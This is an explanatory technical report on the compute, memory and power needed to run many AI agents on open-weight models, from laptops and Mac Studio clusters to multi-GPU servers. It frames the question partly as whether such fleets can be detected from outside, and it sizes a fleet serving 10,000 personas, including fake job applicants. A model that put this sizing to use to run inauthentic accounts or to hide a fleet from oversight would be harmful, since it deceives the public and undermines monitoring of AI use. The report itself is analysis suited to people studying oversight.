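# Hardware for running fleets of AI agents on open models, compared with one person's workstation

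## What an AI agent asks of a computer

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model reads a task, calls a tool such as a web browser or command line, reads the result, and continues until it has finished. A fleet is many agents working at the same time for one operator or purpose. Anyone can build a fleet on an open-weight model, a model whose developer has put its parameters, or weights (the numbers that training adjusts), online for download. People who run the model on their own machines don't need an account with an AI company, so no such company can read the traffic or cut it off.

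People who want to keep track of powerful AI have often focused on training because it is hard to hide. A big training run occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for months, and the site needs a grid connection, cooling equipment and very large chip orders. Running a finished model for one user needs nothing on that scale. It is an open question whether running a thousand or ten thousand agents at once on a downloaded model would take enough equipment to be noticeable from outside. The answer depends partly on how much work a single agent gives a computer.

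### Three turns of a coding agent

Language models handle text as tokens, units that are usually part of a word. A dense model uses every parameter to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks, called experts, and uses a few of them for each token. Its total parameters determine how much memory it fills, since any expert may be needed for the next token. Its active parameters, those used for a given token, determine how much arithmetic that token requires, which is roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter.

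Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) provides realistic token counts, drawn from traces of 43 developers who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. The median model call in those traces took in 875 tokens of new text and produced 214. We can round these to 900 and 200, and assume the agent begins with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and source code.

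In the first turn the model processes all 20,000 tokens. This phase is prefill. The chip can work on many input tokens in parallel, so its arithmetic speed is the main limit. Then the model writes its 200 tokens, which end in a command to run the tests. This phase is decode, and it goes one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. For every token the chip must fetch the active parameters from memory again, which makes memory bandwidth the main limit. (A server can spread that cost by producing tokens for many agents in one pass, which is batching.)

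The tests run and return 900 tokens of error messages. The agent's context, meaning all the text given to its model at a given step, is now 21,100 tokens: the original 20,000, the model's own 200 and the new 900. In the second turn, the model writes a 200-token request for a file and gets 900 tokens back. The third turn starts with a context of 22,200 tokens, and the model writes the fix.

A server that kept no results from earlier turns would prefill 63,300 tokens over these three. During prefill, the model computes intermediate results for each token, called "keys" and "values", which it uses again when processing later tokens. A server that keeps these in memory, in a KV cache, has to prefill only the new text, which is 20,000 tokens in the first turn and 900 in each of the next two, or 21,800 in all. Some services also process the model's last output again, which would add 400 tokens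 here. Zhu and colleagues inferred that this happens with Claude and GPT-5.5.

*Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much memory the cache needs for Llama-2-70B, an older open model. The model has 80 layers, each with 8 KV heads (the parts of a layer that produce keys and values). For each token, every head produces a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up 327,680 bytes per token. The median call in the coding traces reused about 119,000 tokens of earlier context. For Llama-2-70B, that context would take up 39 gigabytes for one agent, about half the memory of an NVIDIA H100, a widely used data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that runs most AI models). Newer designs need much less. At a context of one million tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro's cache is a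 tenth the size of its predecessor's, according to the developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

### Why an agent uses more computing than a chat

An agent calls its model more times per request than a chat assistant does. Arya and colleagues studied 121 million model calls in Microsoft's office products in the summer of 2026. A user's request to the Deep Research agent led to 9.38 model calls on average, compared with 2.49 in the company's enterprise chat, which also uses tools. Zhu and colleagues counted 8.8 calls per request in their coding traces, which is close to the Deep Research figure even though the work is quite different.

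The context also grows as the agent works. In Deep Research, the median context grew from about 10,000 tokens to 68,000 by the thirtieth call. Every call includes the whole context, so total input tokens rise roughly with the square of the number of calls. If the agent in the example ran for 100 turns at the same pace, its model would receive 7.4 million input tokens, of which only about 109,000 would be new.

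In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 real software problems and found that an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. That ratio greatly overstates the difference in computing because it includes tokens read from cache. In Zhu and colleagues' traces, the cache supplied 95.7% of the input, and new input and output together made up less than 5% of all tokens. If the same held for Bai and colleagues' agents, the ratio in freshly processed tokens would be well under a hundred. It would still be large, but it would vary between runs, because the same agent on the same problem typically used twice as many tokens in its most expensive run of four as in its cheapest.

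A long context slows decoding even when it is cached, because the chip has to read the stored context from memory for each new token. Zhu and colleagues saw Codex's decode speed fall from about 74 tokens a second at a context of 12,000 tokens to about 55 near 185,000. Cache entries are also sometimes lost and have to be recomputed. In the coding traces, lost entries caused 3.8 times as much prefill as new text did. Most of those losses came while the developer was reading, thinking or typing, and a fleet that runs without people would have fewer such pauses. *WAKMan* (2026), a paper on managing the KV cache, likewise describes agent sessions as having more turns than conversations and shorter gaps between turns. Based on measurements in *CacheWise* (Tiwari, Peter and colleagues, 2026), the ratio of prefill to decode for coding agents on a server with no cache would be about 21 times that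 of chat.

With the cache intact, the model spends most of its time generating output, a step called decode. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models as agents on a pair of H100s, and decode took between 91% and 98.6% of model time. Their runs also show that a small model can use a lot of compute by taking many turns. Google's Gemma 4 31B, with its reasoning mode off, averaged 109 turns on a set of data-analysis tasks and once reached 786, largely because it kept retrying file edits that failed. With reasoning on, it averaged 18.

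Another difference, which may matter most for fleets, is that chat and coding assistants spend time waiting for their users. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, the model was generating text for only 3.3% of the elapsed time, or 14.5% if each pause is capped at an hour. While a request was in progress, the model generated text 41% of the time and tools ran for the rest. An agent that gets its next task from a program keeps up that 41% around the clock, so it loads the hardware roughly three to twelve times as heavily per hour as an agent with a person at the keyboard.

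### Agents, personas and tasks

Statements about the size of a fleet can refer to quite different things. Concurrent agents are those with a task in progress at the same moment, including any that are waiting for a tool to finish. This is the number that determines how much hardware an operator needs. The number of accounts or personas, such as social-media profiles or fake job applicants, describes what the outside world sees. Tasks completed per day describe output. A simple formula connects them:

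concurrent agents = tasks per day × minutes per task ÷ 1,440

Suppose an operator has 10,000 personas, and each needs one task a day that lasts 4.3 minutes, the average for a request in the coding traces. That adds up to 43,000 agent-minutes a day, which about 30 concurrent agents can supply. At any moment, the model would be writing for about 12 of them, while the other 18 waited for tools and their caches still needed to be kept. If all the personas had to appear active during the same eight hours, the operator would need about 90 concurrent agents. A fleet of 10,000 concurrent agents could complete more than three million such tasks a day.

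"Ten thousand bots" might mean thirty agents running at once or ten thousand, depending mostly on how long each task takes. A few long requests pull the average up to 4.3 minutes, but half of the requests finished within 38 seconds. An agent that spends all day on one hard problem counts as one concurrent agent and completes one task.

### Four open-weight models

Hardware needs depend heavily on the model. Three very large ones and a small one cover most of the range in late 2026.

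| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Arithmetic per token, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 100 billion operations |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 210 billion operations |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion, as in K3 | 210 billion operations |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion (dense) | 54 billion operations |

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, are Chinese companies, and Qwen comes from Alibaba. The last column is twice the active parameters and leaves out the extra work that a long context brings. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 60 times as many parameters as the small Qwen model but needs less than twice the arithmetic for each token. The main difficulty with a very large mixture-of-experts model is holding it in memory. Once an operator has bought enough memory, each token takes fairly little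 arithmetic for a model of that size.

How much memory a model needs also depends on the precision of its stored numbers. The Qwen model takes up 51.8 gibibytes (GiB) at 16 bits per parameter and 28.8 at 8 bits, according to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, is the same size. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026). It is not larger because Moonshot AI trained it to work with 4-bit weights, according to the company's *Kimi K3* page. The model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Moonshot recommends serving it on 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, although the weights alone would fit on far fewer.

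Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the same 2.8 trillion parameters, so hardware estimates for K3 should also apply to K3.1 Pro, unless it generates more tokens for the same task.

### Open and closed models in late 2026

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, which customers can use only through a company's own service. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, put the average lag at four months between January and May 2026. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 Pro was three to six months behind on reasoning tests. When K3 came out in July, Moonshot AI acknowledged in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that the model was still behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, then the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

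K3.1 Pro followed in October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of its weights in early November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which ranked it fourth among all models, open or closed. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has agents carry out jobs on a command line, the score rose from K3's 13% to 67%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, it rose from 47% to 52%, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. The largest gains were in the kind of work that fleets do. Because the model is no larger than K3, an operator who already had the machines for K3 could get these gains by downloading the new weights.

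The lag depends on what one measures. *How far behind are open models?* found open models eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, and four to six months behind on public ones. In hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of six to seven months as of mid-October, a week before K3.1 Pro appeared, when the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Moonshot says it cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights, Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Artificial Analysis scored K3.1 Pro at 64% on its index of cyber skills, up from 41% for K3, but those scores date from October, before the weights were out, so they describe the version on Moonshot's servers.

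### Watts, watt-hours and what to count

Watts measure how fast a machine uses electricity, and watt-hours measure how much it has used. A chip that draws 1,000 watts for a whole day uses 24 kilowatt-hours. Both matter to anyone trying to hide a fleet, because the wiring, the grid connection and the heat leaving the building depend on watts, while the electricity bill depends on watt-hours. A server that runs at full power for one hour a day needs the same cable as one that runs at full power all day, but it uses a twenty-fourth of the energy.

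Published power figures also differ in what they include. GPU-only power is the draw of the chips and their memory. Facility power is everything the site takes from the grid, including power for processors, networking and cooling. For example, a server with eight GPUs at 1,000 watts each has a GPU-only figure of 8 kilowatts. If its processors, fans and network equipment draw another 4 kilowatts, and cooling and electrical losses add a quarter to the total, the site draws 15 kilowatts, nearly twice the GPU-only figure. Data-centre operators often quote power usage effectiveness, the ratio of the whole site's power to that of its computing equipment, which is 1.25 in this example. That ratio accounts only for cooling and electrical losses, so multiplying the GPU-only figure by it gives 10 kilowatts, a third too low.

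## What one person can run at home

A home machine draws all its power from a wall socket, so a cheap plug-in meter can measure nearly everything that would count as facility power in a data centre. Home equipment for running open-weight models comes in roughly three sizes. In the table, "bits" means bits per parameter.

| Equipment | Largest useful model | Output for one agent | Power at the wall | Price, late 2026 |
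|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop or small desktop, 128 GB | Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits, or DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 2 | about 28 tokens a second for Qwen (estimate) | up to about 145 W | about $3,650 to $8,500 for a desktop |
| One Mac Studio, 512 GB | GLM-5.2 at 4 bits | 17.7 tokens a second on the 2025 machine, perhaps 26 on the 2026 one | up to 270 W in 2025, rated at 480 W in 2026 | $22,299 |
| Four Mac Studios, 2 TB | Kimi K3 at about 2.3 bits | 14.7 tokens a second on 2025 machines | about 1,000 W for 2025 machines | about $89,000 |

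The Mac Studio is a desktop computer about 20 centimetres square. Hobbyists like it because its processor and GPU share one large pool of memory, while a high-end gaming card has only 32 GB of its own.

### The speed limit for one user

Decode speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which is why Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon’s local AI performance with the Mac Studio* (2026) focuses on that figure when comparing home machines. For a single user, the upper limit is:

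tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights read per token

A dense model with 70 billion parameters fills about 40 GB at 4 bits, and the chip must read all of it to generate each token. The M3 Ultra, the chip in the best Mac Studio of 2025, reads up to 819 GB a second, which limits it to about 20 tokens a second. According to SpecPicks, Jeff Geerling, who publishes hardware tests, measured 14.08 tokens a second for Llama 2 70B, or 69% of that limit. Pinggy's *Self-Hosting LLMs on the 512GB M5 Ultra Mac Studio* (2026) gives 60 to 80% as the range to expect.

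For a mixture-of-experts model, the bytes per token are roughly the file size multiplied by the share of parameters that are active. The true number is usually somewhat higher, because compressed files tend to keep the layers that every token uses at higher precision. The next table compares the limit with measured speeds for two dense models and two mixture-of-experts models, all at about 4 bits. Pinggy collected the results for Llama 405B and GLM-5.2. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) gives the range for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

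| Model | Chip | Read per token | Limit, tokens/s | Measured, tokens/s | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B (dense) | M3 Ultra | 223 GB | 3.7 | 2.9 | 79% |
| Llama 2 70B (dense) | M3 Ultra | 40 GB | 20 | 14.1 | 69% |
| GLM-5.2 (40 billion active of 743 billion) | M3 Ultra | 23 GB | 36 | 17.7 | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120b (5 billion active of 117 billion) | M4 Max | 2.7 GB | 199 | 40–60 | 20–30% |

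The formula predicts speed well for dense models but greatly overestimates it for sparse ones. When a chip reads less than 3 GB per token, other work, such as choosing the experts and starting many small calculations, probably takes up most of the time. Tom's Hardware saw the same pattern when comparing two chips. The M4 Max has twice the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's GB10, a chip for small desktops, but it generated text only 1.5 times as fast with gpt-oss-120b.

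The limit also leaves out the time spent reading the KV cache. In a test that Pinggy cites, a dense 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on an M3 Ultra generated 31.2 tokens a second at a context of 1,000 tokens and 8.5 at 128,000. Agents spend much of their time at long contexts, so at home they will often run much slower than these tables show.

Sparse models suit home machines best. GLM-5.2, a sparse model, is nearly twice the size of the dense Llama 405B but generates text six times as fast. A single user can't batch many requests so that they share each read of the weights, as a busy server does.

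### A laptop or a single graphics card

The largest MacBook Pro had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026. Its memory bandwidth rose by about half, from 400 to 614 GB a second, but the models that fit in it improved far more. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that could run on the machine at 5 tokens a second or more, using the Artificial Analysis index of general ability. In May 2024, Llama 3 70B led with a score of 10. Qwen 2.5 72B reached 16 that autumn, and no listed model had beaten it by the following March. By October 2025 gpt-oss-120b had reached 33, and in May 2026 DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller relative of V4 Pro, reached 47.

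Sparse models account for much of the jump. A dense 70-billion-parameter model wrote only 8 to 12 tokens a second on an M4 Max laptop, so a bigger dense model would have been too slow even if it had fitted. A mixture-of-experts model could use the spare memory without slowing down. Compression also helped. A volunteer's version of DeepSeek V4 Flash fits the model's 284 billion parameters in 81 GB by storing most of its experts at about 2 bits per parameter and the more sensitive layers at 8.

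The article describes the rise as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a model that scores 20 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 10 in any clear sense. The scores also come from full-precision versions on servers, and a compressed copy at home does somewhat worse. Qwen3.6-27B is the more convincing example. It scored 46, one point less than DeepSeek V4 Flash, and takes up only 15 GB at 4 bits. Compression to that level typically lowers a dense model's score by one to three points, which would still leave it far ahead of anything a laptop could run in early 2025.

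At 15 GB per token, this model can generate at most 41 tokens a second on an M5 Max laptop, and about 28 is realistic. Sparse models are faster. In *A New Toy*, the developer SomeOddCodeGuy measured generation at 68 tokens a second and prompt processing at about 1,450 tokens a second on an M5 Max running a Qwen model with 3 billion active parameters.

Tom's Hardware listed shop prices between $3,650 and $8,499 for small desktops with 128 GB of memory and NVIDIA's GB10, AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 or Apple's M4 Max. An M4 Max desktop draws at most 145 watts, measured at the wall, according to Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information*.

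A gaming computer can be faster but uses more power. According to SpecPicks, the RTX 5090 card has 32 GB of memory, is rated at 575 watts and lists for $1,999. It has more memory bandwidth than Apple's newest desktop chip, so its speed limit for Qwen3.6-27B at 4 bits is above 80 tokens a second. The card can't hold much more than that model and its context.

A model too large for memory can still run if the software leaves its experts on the solid-state drive and fetches the ones it needs for each token. Willison reported in March 2026 that Daniel Isaac had run the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 this way on a 128 GB M4 Max at about 1.7 tokens a second. At that speed, an agent would need about two minutes to write a 200-token tool call. This might be fast enough for one hard question overnight, but hardly for work that takes a hundred turns.

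### A workstation with 512 GB

The 2026 Mac Studio with the M5 Ultra chip has up to 512 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 1.2 TB a second, according to Apple's *Mac Studio* page. The 512 GB version costs $22,299, and customers who ordered it at the end of October had to wait until late November or early December, Miller (2026) reported in *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*.

Models that a single user can run have improved, but the memory needed to run them has more than doubled in price. A Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra and 512 GB of memory cost $9,499 in March 2025, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. Apple withdrew it a year later during a worldwide memory shortage. NVIDIA's alternative, the GB300 DGX Station, has 748 GB and costs about $91,100.

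The largest model that runs well on one of these machines is Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which takes 418 GB at 4 bits. By default macOS lets the GPU use only about three quarters of the memory, or 384 GB, so the owner first has to raise that limit with a command. Pinggy estimates that GLM-5.2 would run at 26 tokens a second on the M5 Ultra, scaling up the older chip's 17.7 in proportion to bandwidth. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, also fits at 4 bits but leaves very little room for context.

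Compressing an even larger model further to make it fit is usually not worth the loss in accuracy. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, tested how often versions of GLM-5.3 predicted the next token correctly. The 4-bit version scored 94.3%, the 2-bit version 78.5% and the 1-bit version 72.6%. Kimi K3 needs 610 GB even at 1 bit, though MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* reports that someone ran K3 on a single 512 GB M3 Ultra at up to 3 tokens a second.

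Many people won't need a model that size. In *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, Viticci (2026) described running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, on a 256 GB machine for several days. He made this model the default for his personal assistants and also used local models as helpers under GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's coding app. The machine costs $10,799 with the smallest drive.

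Apple measured the M3 Ultra with 512 GB drawing 9 watts when idle and at most 270 watts at the wall. Apple rates the 2026 machine at a maximum continuous power of 480 watts, though it may well draw less while running a model. Even at 480 watts around the clock, it would use 11.5 kilowatt-hours a day.

### Four machines joined together

For a model like Kimi K3, hobbyists connect several Mac Studios. They usually use tensor parallelism, in which each machine holds a slice of every layer and works on every token. The machines have to exchange partial results at each layer before starting the next, so speed depends heavily on the connection's delay. If a model needs 120 exchanges per token and each takes 300 microseconds, the exchanges add up to 36 milliseconds and limit the cluster to about 28 tokens a second, however fast its chips are. At 50 microseconds each, they add up to 6 milliseconds.

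Those two delays, from Geerling's *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (2025), are for connections before and after Apple added remote direct memory access (RDMA) in December 2025. RDMA lets one machine read another's memory without going through the usual network software. Weinbach (2025) reported in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* that Kimi K2 ran at 5 tokens a second over a standard connection and 25 with RDMA.

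Apple had lent Geerling four M3 Ultra machines worth just under $40,000. According to AppleInsider, he ran Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters with 32 billion active, at 21.6 tokens a second on two machines and 28.3 on all four, an increase of 31%. The prerelease software was unstable enough that Geerling was glad to have a script for rebooting the whole cluster. A later user guide, *Tensor-Parallel Serving Across Two Mac Studios*, describes many hours of setup and several reboots with only two machines.

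Kimi K3 is the largest model in these home tests. Alex Ziskind, who tests AI hardware, ran it on four Mac Studios with 512 GB each. According to the summary in MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster*, the cluster processed prompts at about 238 tokens a second and generated about 14.7. MindStudio, which sells AI software, puts the price at around $16,000 per machine, or $64,000 in all. That per-machine price is well above Apple's 2025 starting price, perhaps because of larger drives or the shortage. Four new 512 GB machines would cost $89,196.

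Ziskind's version of K3 kept all 896 experts but took up 817 GB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter, compared with 1.56 TB for the original. If compression hurts K3 as much as it hurts GLM-5.3, the model on these four Macs was noticeably weaker than the one in published benchmarks. The original weights would fit in 2 TB of memory, but generating each token would require reading almost twice as much data.

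Clusters fall much further below the speed limit than single machines do. K3 at this compression reads about 30 GB per token, so the combined bandwidth of four M3 Ultras would allow 108 tokens a second. The cluster reached 14% of that. Geerling's run of Kimi K2 Thinking reached about 17% of its limit. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 40 billion active parameters, according to Voorhees (2026) in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, an Over 800 Billion Parameter Model*. In Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), four M5 Ultra machines ran it at just over 36 tokens a second. That is about 18% of the limit, and less than one M5 Ultra could theoretically manage if the model fitted on it. People mostly buy the extra machines for their memory.

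Geerling's machines were almost silent and each ran at under 250 watts, so four of them draw about 1,000 watts, like a small electric heater. At that power and 14.7 tokens a second, K3 would take 19 hours and use 19 kilowatt-hours to generate a million tokens. Four M5 Ultras at their full rating would need 1,920 watts, slightly more than an ordinary 15-amp household circuit in the United States can deliver.

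### Six minutes to read a context

For an agent, the cluster's reading speed of 238 tokens a second can matter more than its writing speed. A context of 88,000 tokens is ordinary for a research or coding agent well into its task. If the cluster has to read all of it from scratch, the agent waits just over six minutes before it starts writing. The wait could be longer, because reading slows as the context grows. In one set of M3 Ultra tests that Pinggy cites, reading speed fell from 345 tokens a second with a context of 1,000 tokens to 154 with a context of 128,000.

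The cluster is usable if its KV cache stays intact. A turn with 900 new input tokens and 200 output tokens takes about 17 seconds, most of it spent generating the output. The 100-turn coding job from the previous section, with 109,000 new input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, would take half an hour plus the time its tools take to run. Without a cache, the cluster would have to read 7.4 million tokens, and the job would take about nine hours.

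One person can run a single agent on K3 if the work can tolerate delays and the cluster keeps its cache. Delays grow when the agent launches helpers with their own contexts or opens several long documents. If ten agents each started with a new context of 88,000 tokens, the cluster would take an hour to process them. Batching wouldn't help much, because computation limits the speed of prefill and every new token requires more of it.

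In Ziskind's test, the K3 cluster took about four hours to build a web application from a detailed prompt. A cloud service finished the same job in about 15 minutes. The service used different models, including Opus 5 and GPT 5.6, so hardware explains only part of the difference.

Newer equipment should shorten the wait. Apple's M5 chips have dedicated circuits for the matrix arithmetic of prefill, and in Apple's tests an M5 produced its first token 3.3 to 4.1 times as fast as an M4. Two machines can also split the work. Willison described how EXO, which makes clustering software, used NVIDIA's DGX Spark to process the prompt and a Mac with an M3 Ultra to generate the output. The Spark has almost four times the Mac's arithmetic speed but a third of its memory bandwidth. In a test by Tom's Hardware, a GB10 machine generated text more slowly than an M4 Max but used less energy for the same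 job, because it processed the prompt much faster.

### Fourteen graphics cards and 42 agents

Some hobbyists build rigs with many graphics cards to run many agents at once. nodehome's *Parallel Agent Serving Is A Hardware Shape Now* relays a public post by Ahmad Osman about a rig of 14 RTX 3090s, a gaming card from 2020. The rig reportedly served 42 agents in parallel on Qwen3.6-27B, each with room for a context of 256,000 tokens. Osman stored the weights at 6 bits per parameter and the KV cache at 8 bits per number.

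The number of agents is plausible given the available memory, but the claimed context length is a stretch. Fourteen 24 GB cards have 336 GB of memory in total. One copy of the weights takes about 20 GB, which leaves roughly 7.5 GB per agent, or 29 kilobytes per token for a full context of 256,000 tokens. Llama-2-70B needs eleven times that per token, so the claim depends on a very compact cache. The claim is more plausible if 256,000 tokens was the maximum for any agent and most used far less.

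This rig is harder to accommodate in a home than a stack of Macs. NVIDIA rates the RTX 3090 at 350 watts, so 14 of them can draw 4.9 kilowatts, not counting the rest of the computer. Many homes can supply that much, but it takes several ordinary household circuits, or one meant for an appliance such as an electric cooker, unless the owner limits the cards' power.

At 4.3 minutes per task, the average in the coding traces, 42 concurrent agents could complete about 14,000 tasks a day, more than enough for the operator with 10,000 personas who each need one task a day. However, the 4.3-minute average came from commercial services, and nodehome gives no speeds for the rig. If the rig's agents took three times as long, they could still handle about 4,700 personas.

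## How many agents share one server

The 42 agents on the hobbyist's rig could run side by side because they all used the same model. A server needs to hold the model in memory only once. Each additional agent needs memory only for its own context, and it slows the others down a little. Data-centre servers share a model among more agents, so a fleet needs far less hardware than it would with one workstation per agent.

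### One pass for the whole batch

Batching works because a chip that has fetched a weight from memory can use it for many agents before fetching the next one. In each pass, the server produces one token for every agent that is ready to write, and it also has to read each of those agents' KV caches. Agents whose contexts start with the same text, such as the same instructions, can share the cache for that text but not for anything after it.

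As long as memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, speed follows from two formulas:

time per pass = (weights + agents × cache per agent) ÷ memory bandwidth

tokens per second = agents ÷ time per pass

A third formula gives the largest possible batch:

largest batch = (total memory − weights − working space) ÷ cache per agent

A server with eight H200 GPUs has 1,128 GB of memory, by NVIDIA's ratings. The weights of Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, take up 140 GB at 16 bits per parameter, which leaves 988 GB. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) calculated in *SAGA* that a session with a context of 32,768 tokens needs about 10.7 GB of cache. The server therefore has room for 92 sessions, or about 80 if the software keeps a tenth of the memory as working space.

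| Agents writing at once | Data read per pass | Tokens/s for each agent | Tokens/s for the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 GB | 255 | 255 |
| 10 | 247 GB | 155 | 1,550 |
| 50 | 675 GB | 57 | 2,840 |
| 92 | 1,124 GB | 34 | 3,140 |

These are upper limits, and a real server will fall short of them. With 92 agents, the server produces 12 times as many tokens as with one, so each token costs a twelfth as much. Most of the gain comes from the first 50 agents. Going from 50 to 92 raises output by only a tenth, because by then almost 90% of the memory reads are for the agents' caches, which batching can't share.

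The savings are much larger with short contexts. At 2,000 tokens each, 100 agents need a total of 66 GB of cache, and the server could generate up to 18,700 tokens a second, 68 times as many as for one such agent. Chat services with short conversations come close to this case, but agents deep into a task have much longer contexts.

Arithmetic sets another limit:

tokens per second ≤ arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × active parameters)

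Eight H200s can perform about 7.9 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, enough for about 56,000 tokens a second with this model. If agents had almost no context to read, arithmetic would become the bottleneck at about 200 agents per batch. The 92 agents with long contexts use only about 6% of this arithmetic capacity, so the server runs out of memory first. The unused capacity is useful for prefill.

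### Mixture-of-experts models need bigger batches

In a mixture-of-experts model, agents in the same batch usually need different experts. If Kimi K3 chose its 16 of 896 experts at random for each token, the share of experts that a pass had to read would be:

share read = 1 − (1 − 16/896)^agents

If experts are chosen at random, one agent needs 1.8% of them, ten agents need 16%, a hundred need 84% and two hundred need 97%. Ten agents together read nine times as many experts as one agent does, so sharing a server saves almost no expert reading. A hundred read 47 times as many, which halves the reading per agent. Another agent adds almost no reading only once a few hundred share the server. In practice, some experts are chosen more often than others, so agents overlap somewhat more than they would at random. Agents also share the layers that every token uses, even when there are only a few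 agents.

Operators of large sparse models therefore benefit from putting many agents in one place. Batches can also grow larger before arithmetic becomes the limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 33 times as many total parameters as active ones, so at the same precision it would need a batch roughly 33 times as large as a dense model's to keep the chips' arithmetic units busy.

Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) point out in *AgentX* that Kimi K3 doesn't fit on a single server with eight B200s, the NVIDIA generation after the H200. One way to run it is to divide the experts among the GPUs and send each token to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs. Each expert then processes tokens from agents across the whole group, but the GPUs have to exchange data at every layer. The vLLM project (2026), which develops a popular free program for serving models, found in tests that spreading K3's experts over 16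 GPUs in a rack-scale system gave better results than an eight-GPU arrangement once each GPU had more than three requests in its batch.

### How agents differ from chat users

AgentX is a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that replays recorded coding sessions. According to vLLM, the median session has 43 turns, and the median model call takes in 142,000 tokens and writes 444. More than 96% of the input repeats earlier context, which the server can reuse if it is still cached. For Llama-3-70B, a context of 142,000 tokens would occupy 47 GB, so the eight H200s could hold only 21 such agents.

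An operator can shorten contexts by having the model summarise its earlier work, but a summary near the beginning makes the cache for all later text unusable, because a cached token can be reused only if everything before it is unchanged. In tests reported in *EFFICIENTAGENT* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), summarising cut the share of input found in cache from 96.5% to between 51% and 61%.

Agents also stop to wait for their tools, and these waits vary widely. Guo and colleagues report that running code takes a median of 180 milliseconds, but one run in a hundred takes 28 seconds or more. If each agent spends 41% of its time writing, as in the coding traces from the first section, and all caches stay on the GPUs, the H200 server can hold 92 concurrent agents. About 38 of them would be writing at once, each at up to 70 tokens a second.

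People cause much longer pauses. In Microsoft's Deep Research, Arya and colleagues found that gaps before a new user request made up 7% of gaps but 93% of idle time. A fleet without human users avoids most of this idle time and wastes less memory on idle caches.

An agent can start sub-agents to handle parts of a task. Sub-agents appear in 44% of AgentX sessions, with a median of four in each of those sessions. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* describes how several can start in the same turn, each with its own cache, causing spikes in memory demand. If ten agents on the full H200 server each started four sub-agents with contexts of 10,000 tokens, the new caches would need 131 GB, and the server would have to remove about 12 of the 92 long sessions to make room.

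### When the cache overflows

To make room, serving programs usually remove, or evict, the cache that has gone unused for longest. This works well enough for chat, where an idle user may never return. But an agent waiting for a slow tool will almost certainly return, and if its cache has been evicted, the server has to process its whole context again.

In the H200 example, a normal turn with 900 new input tokens and 200 output tokens takes about 96 milliseconds of the server's time, if the chips reach half their rated arithmetic speed. Prefill accounts for a third of that. If the server has to rebuild the full 32,768-token context, the turn takes 1.2 seconds. A server that lost its caches at every turn would complete about one-thirteenth as many turns.

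Servers can get stuck in a cycle in which rebuilding one agent's cache pushes out another that some agent will soon need. Chen, Ye and colleagues measured this in *CONCUR* (2026) with DeepSeek-V3 on 16 H100s. A batch of 32 agents finished in 1,226 seconds, but a batch of 40 took 3,877. In a longer trace, memory stayed nearly full for over 90% of the run, yet few requests could reuse context stored there, and recomputation took 49% of the total time.

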